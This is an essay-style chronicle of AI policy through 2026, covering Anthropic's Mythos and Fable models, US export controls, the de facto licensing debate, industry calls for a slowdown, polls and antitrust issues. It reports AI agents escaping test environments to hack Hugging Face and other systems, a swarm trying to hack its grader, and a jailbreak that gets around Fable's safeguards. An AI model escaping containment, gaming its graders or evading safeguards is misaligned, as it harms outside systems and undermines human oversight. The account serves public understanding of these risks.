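On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws in a few weeks that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who knows of such a flaw may be able to use it to break in until somebody repairs it. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and often worked out how to exploit them too.

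Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several dozen other organizations so they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar tool. On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the model was finding them faster than people could check and fix them.

The British government also tested Claude Mythos Preview, so the evidence of its abilities did not come only from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing its product as powerful. David Sacks, who had recently been Trump's adviser on AI, remarked that the company was good at "scaring people" when it launched something. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that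 level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment. Sacks was wrong if he meant that the danger was mostly marketing, but nobody had shown that the model could bring down a major bank.

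### Why officials believed this warning

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. Finance ministers and central bankers in other countries also held emergency meetings. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators were looking at what criminals might do with such a model. Banks felt especially exposed because many still run decades-old software alongside newer systems, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026).

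These people did not usually worry about AI. Mythos Preview gave them the convincing evidence that Sammy Martin thought officials were waiting for and that the blackmail tests of 2025 had not provided. A bank's engineers could confirm that a flaw in their own software was real without accepting any theory about what AI might want or become. Mythos Preview also threatened something that finance ministries exist to protect.

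By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, went further, saying in an interview that companies should release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Gary Marcus had suggested much the same to the Senate in 2023, but neither party had acted on it.

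The administration was badly split. Some officials wanted mandatory vetting of every new model, while others wanted it only for companies seeking government contracts, The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reported. On May 21 Trump was due to sign a compromise under which companies could choose to submit models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, and Lawfare noted that some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. The argument about China, which had helped defeat stricter rules in 2024 and 2025, now stopped even a voluntary program, though only for twelve days.

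### The order of June 2

The order that Trump signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners might receive the model well before the public did.

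Trump also included a disclaimer. Nothing in that part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump's order asked companies to give officials the model itself, which was much more than Biden's reporting rule had asked for, but companies could refuse. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as a way of putting off real rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, was more favorable, arguing that it contained the basic structure of a workable system and only needed to be made mandatory. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models narrowly, or if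 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### Amodei asks for more

Soon after Trump signed the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave an unusually frank account of how safety advocates had chosen their demands. He wrote that Anthropic and many others had concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and collecting data about jobs, which were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible".

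Amodei now wanted a law requiring an outside body to test every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. It could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism. Amodei added that much harsher measures might be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

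He welcomed Trump's order but worried that such early actions were at least a year behind the technology. At the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report*, the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year.

Amodei gave two reasons for the earlier restraint. One was that politicians would not have listened. The other was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the real problem. If the second reason is right, advocates would have been wrong to demand more even if politicians would have agreed.

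The first reason is also open to doubt, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei wrote in June that he'd had "mixed feelings" about the bill. His admission suggests that Nate Soares was right that at least one very influential company was timid, though it doesn't show that candor would have succeeded.

### Nineteen days without Fable

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, a more restricted model, but stronger safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch off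 both models for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open procedure.

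This is one side's account, and the government published neither its letter nor its evidence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the order and wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

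Export controls can lead to a product recall at home because American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in California. The Commerce Department can also tell a company privately that it needs a license for certain exports, and had done so fairly often with chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described this power as the most likely legal basis for the order, and called the order's breadth unprecedented.

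Some observers thought the government was mainly punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model itself had frightened officials very much. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic".

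A grudge may well have affected how harshly the government acted, but it can't be the whole explanation. Two weeks later, officials also held back a model from OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this process should become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

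Also on June 26, the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and the public regained access on July 1. Anthropic meanwhile said that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The government thus got early access to Anthropic's models after an emergency order, whereas under Trump's June 2 order it could only request such access.

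### Licensing in practice

On August 4 the White House briefed a few invited companies on the finished framework and told them it would not publish the text. Attendees described its contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that posed national security risks, but didn't clearly define either term. It left out open models, although nobody can recall those after their release. Sources told The Daily Signal that officials might add them later (*SCOOP*, 2026). On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. Allen (2026) complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public did not know which companies were involved or what legal authority the government was relying on.

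In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, called this a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had made the case at length in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that the government now set the standard a model had to meet, influenced who could use it early, and decided when the public could have it. Conner thought it made little sense to call OpenAI's cooperation voluntary, because the company agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

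Conner worried mainly about abuse. Under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a company in which his family had invested, or could give his own party early access before an election. Conner wanted Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided that it disclosed its reasons and courts could review the decision.

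Some on the right also saw the order as a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that events had confirmed the foundation's earlier view that the order amounted to an involuntary approval system. Thierer predicted in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done.

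One argument against calling the framework licensing is that a company can legally release a frontier model without showing it to the government, whereas selling a new drug without approval is illegal. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes one person calling the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". The export controls came from a separate law, applied to two models and lasted less than three weeks. On June 8, a writer for Just Security also argued that courts would immediately stop any permit system that Congress hadn't authorized. That prediction remained untested because the Commerce Department used a different power four days later, and Anthropic complied and negotiated.

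| | Amodei's proposal | June 2 order and August framework | June 12 export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes, officially | No |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks in the order; undefined national security risks in the framework | Reportedly a jailbreak that helps find software flaws |
| Can the government stop a model? | Yes | No | Yes, by denying it to foreigners |
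| Published rules? | Yes, in a law | The order only | No |
| Protection against favoritism? | Yes | None made public | None made public |

Conner's description fits how the leading American companies behaved in the summer of 2026 better than the official one does. Whether the pressure will last is less clear. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, while a company that submits a model may have to wait 30 days, so a company that defies the government could lose fewer days of sales than one that complies. Defiance is still risky because the next order might have no end date, and because customers and investors dislike a product that can suddenly become unavailable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The system therefore depends on companies believing that the government would issue another such order, and a court ruling or a new president could change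 that belief.

### Congress and the people building the models

Congress did not order any of this. Several senators wrote to the administration asking what was in the framework, and members introduced or circulated bills including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a bipartisan proposal. The Congressional Research Service also pointed to a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set rules for transparency and for security testing of frontier models. None of these had become law by the end of August, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is not long for Congress, but Anthropic took only about two months to go from announcing a model it considered too dangerous to release to selling one with similar abilities.

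In July, people who work in AI signed a petition asking for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt, although companies had no way to check whether their rivals were complying. These tools would have to exist before anyone could agree on a slower pace and verify it.

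The petition was about automated research, which one of Matthew Barnett's critics had expected to advance faster than regulation. Amodei had listed it as one of four dangers, but Trump's order didn't mention it. In September, several company leaders went further and called for a slowdown themselves.

### Other governments

Governments outside the United States made more rules and used less force. India hosted the next international summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February, before Mythos was known outside Anthropic and its partners. The hosts emphasized access to AI for poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, many more than at Bletchley or Paris. But the declaration was voluntary and contained little about extreme risks, and the leader of the American delegation said that the United States totally rejected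 global governance of AI.

The same month, the United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI, which will publish regular assessments but cannot make rules. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the appointments. The panel will help governments that cannot afford their own AI Security Institute, but a yearly report is slow when models can go from failing a simulated cyberattack to completing it within a year.

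South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22. Among other duties, it requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or around $20,000, which Anthropic would take in within about a minute and a half at the revenue rate used earlier for California's $1 million fine. The government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

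Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, and the law now mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. Chinese officials also included loss of control in a safety framework they published in 2025, but it isn't binding. As in 2023, the binding rules mostly concerned chatbots' output to the public.

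### How this compares with what researchers expected

In Marius Hobbhahn's scenario, even 1,000 deaths caused with a stolen model led to no major law. In 2026 the American government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of a reported jailbreak, though there were no known victims. Hardly any forecasters had expected such a forceful response, especially from a president who had campaigned against AI regulation. It supports the views of Stefan Schubert, who had found Hobbhahn's scenario implausible, and Paul Christiano, who had expected governments to react forcefully to a company with dangerous power.

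Barnett's forecast of stricter rules was less accurate than it may seem, because the government became stricter but made almost no rules. SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas the Commerce Department needed only one unpublished letter. Officials can withdraw such a restriction as quickly as they impose it, and a company that wants to comply can't find out what they require. The events of June support Barnett's advice to worry about the quality of regulation.

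The government also reacted to a narrower danger than the one researchers had been warning about. Biden's order had covered models that might escape human control, while Trump's was about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service saw in it a broader shift from AI safety to security. In a memorandum signed three days later, Trump did tell national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable". An article quoting the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found few of the core concerns about AI safety in the leaked parts of the August framework.

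This omission became hard to excuse in July, when two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. The incident was far from a takeover, but it was the kind of accident that safety researchers had described for years.

The framework would probably not have prevented the damage that the OpenAI models did during testing. In August, officials asked companies for models as close as possible to public release, not for early versions, so the government would not yet have seen models at that stage.

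## Company leaders ask for a slowdown, September to December 2026

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to and the website had nothing to do with their task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective". Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Yet by mid-September, leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. President Trump called efforts to slow it a "conspiracy", and Congress could not agree on a bill.

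### The warnings that came first

Other companies had similar but less serious accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In September, employees also issued warnings. Jacob Coxon quit a research job at Anthropic and warned that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. That figure was not extreme for a safety researcher, since the median estimate in the February survey of safety leaders was a 25%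 chance of extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, but Hubinger was a senior employee of a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

### Nine hours on September 12

Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. An hour later Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk, whose company xAI was now called SpaceXAI, had stayed out of other calls for a slowdown since signing the 2023 pause letter. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported that Altman had ruled out taking OpenAI public that year because the company had too much safety work to do.

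Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This is an early and partial form of the intelligence explosion that Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected to happen in a basement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most forecasts of catastrophe, this one has a date, so people can check by September 2027 whether AI agents have become that capable.

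Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed starting with "embedded evaluators", staff from an independent group such as METR, which tests AI models. They would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.

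Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast AI could advance without checks. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments that included a way to verify compliance.

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

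This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't apply to the rest of his plan. Training evaluators, clarifying competition law and negotiating with China did not require models as capable as those of 2026. Governments and companies could have started on all three in 2023, and the pause letter had asked for some of that work.

### Trump and Congress respond

Trump made his remark about a conspiracy on Monday, September 14. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also urged caution and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. House members had been begging Johnson to keep the chamber in session so they could act on AI. He told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with the companies.

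Democrats were more eager to act. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. Barack Obama urged anyone thinking of running for president to develop a clear plan for AI. Some Republicans were alarmed too. Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Altman in 2023, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Trump's ally Steve Bannon agreed to speak at the same conference as Sanders.

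Senators from both parties doubted that Congress would do much. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't even passed a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

The Associated Press noted that Washington had acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, people were already losing their savings or their lives. Sammy Martin had argued in 2023 that officials act once they see convincing evidence. By September 2026, AI agents had escaped and the heads of the leading laboratories had issued warnings. These events led to hearings, briefings and an investigation, but not a law. At least for Congress, Warner's explanation therefore fits better than Martin's.

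### A Senate bill that stalled

Congress already had AI bills to consider. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Over the summer, a House committee passed 11 AI bills, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

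The Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating the AI bill most likely to become law in 2026. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were already divided over how far the bill should go.

Negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft on September 14. The law would have gone further than California's SB 53 and explicitly given the government the power it had improvised in June. States would have lost much of their authority over AI in exchange for these federal protections, whereas the ten-year ban on state AI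 laws proposed in 2025 had offered them nothing.

The companies disagreed about the bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks might end with the industry policing itself. They may have worried because a power to block models is of little use if officials have only the company's own tests to rely on.

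The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, published her own framework, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). At the end of November, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Any bill it has not passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

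### A "morally binding" accord

On the day the Senate talks came to a halt in public, Trump gathered the companies at the White House. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not refer only to AI that far exceeds humans.)

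Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control. It should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems they aren't supposed to touch. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

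The accord went further than what the companies had promised the White House in 2023, when nobody had asked for outside auditors of a company's controls or a board committee. It was also fairly close to Amodei's first step. But none of its four layers would slow AI development, and it had no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that the accord left open the possibility of later laws. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is true, an internal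 team that cannot overrule executives may offer little protection.

### Three polls in September

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 U.S. adults from September 24 to 28. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

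A national survey of adults released by the Quinnipiac University Poll on September 30 found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. When asked about requiring independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed.

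CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They worried that AI would take jobs and that models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

The polls do not show that the public had suddenly turned against fast development. In July 2023 YouGov asked American voters for the AI Policy Institute whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, and slowing down won easily. No two of the questions below have exactly the same wording, but each lets people choose speed:

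| Poll | Answer in favor of caution | Answer in favor of speed |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | Slow AI development down: 72% | Speed it up: 8% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop faster with fewer rules: 9% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly: 64% | Too slowly: 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development: 86% | Oppose them: 9% |

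The last column has hardly changed in three years. The caution column varies more, but most of that variation is probably due to differences in the questions. AP-NORC let people say that the pace was about right, while Quinnipiac asked whether they supported a policy, a format that tends to increase agreement. These polls suggest that the company leaders had come to support what most of the public had wanted since 2023.

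Worry about human survival seems to have grown. In January 2023, Monmouth found 55% very or somewhat worried, compared with 73% when Quinnipiac asked a similar question later. The share who were very worried rose from 25% to 38%. Part of the rise may come from the wording, because Monmouth asked about worry and Quinnipiac about concern, which is a milder word. Quinnipiac also published its poll after weeks of news about rogue agents, so some of the alarm may fade.

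The 73% is also weaker evidence of concern about rogue AI than it appears, because many of those people were more afraid of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. At least 25% of all Americans (73 + 52 − 100) must therefore have been concerned about survival but more afraid of human misuse. Seth Lazar and his co-authors had ranked the two dangers the same way in 2023. Amodei's plan deals with both, but the event that prompted it involved autonomous AI, the danger that fewer people chose.

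Democrats and Republicans had hardly differed about a pause in 2023, but in the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Most Republicans therefore disagreed with the pace Trump favored. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Company leaders did even worse, with 74% of people in Quinnipiac's poll having little or no trust in them, which matters because an accord without legal force relies heavily on that trust.

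### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

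The subscribers' claim has a basis in American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. If four carmakers agreed to delay their new models by a year, buyers would have a strong case. But the subscribers need to prove an agreement. It is not obvious that four executives made one by saying publicly that they like the same essay, and each company may legally slow down on its own.

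The second step of Amodei's plan has a more serious problem. It requires companies to agree on limits, which could violate antitrust law, and the accord doesn't solve this. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had fixed prices with the apparent approval of federal officials, because Congress had not authorized it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

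The lawsuit gives companies another reason to want a law. If Congress required all of them to slow down, they would not need to prove that they hadn't conspired. Companies can also use the legal uncertainty as an excuse for not slowing down, since antitrust law does not stop any company from delaying its own model.

### Anthropic delays a model

Sacks had made that point on the night of September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". (Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.)

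On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

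In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors had not agreed to wait.

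Anthropic would need about 146 of these 2.5-day delays to gain one year, the lower end of what Amodei had hoped for in September. A delay that every leading company observed would presumably achieve far more, which is his argument for a law. In the November essay he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considered a full pause neither possible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

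### OpenAI proposes a limit

The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

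Such an agreement needs a number that everyone can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so the companies would agree not to go below a certain figure until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

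On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but criticized the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity alone would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make an agent much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can also reward models for cheating their graders, as the swarm had tried to do in July, so the limit might make AI more dangerous.

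### Alarm, self-interest or a gift to China

The company leaders' actions in the fall are some evidence that their alarm was sincere. Anthropic delayed a model and limited its releases while competing for customers. Altman gave up taking OpenAI public that year, though Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers put every risk they can think of into such documents.

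*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the best case that the companies were trying to write their own rules. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that he wanted the government to impose practices Anthropic had already adopted. Amodei also went ahead with selling shares despite his worries.

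Karpf was particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argued that an evaluator paid a fifth of that, or $80,000, for similar work would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one paid as much as Anthropic's staff would probably be living on money from the same investors. Karpf expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and preferred that the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively.

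This is a strong objection to the White House accord and to any evaluators a company can dismiss. It is less fair to Amodei, who wanted governments to require the evaluators and had asked in June for a law letting the government block models. Anthropic also distrusted the Senate talks, partly because they might let the industry regulate itself. A company can want rules that are strict and also suit its interests, so its motives matter less than who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and what happens when they object.

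Berkowitz suggested another motive. An election was 51 days away and Sanders was proposing to outlaw the most advanced AI, so putting safety first might have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

Sacks and other technology investors argued that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would catch up, and that nobody in China had similarly changed their mind. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. Amodei largely conceded it, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

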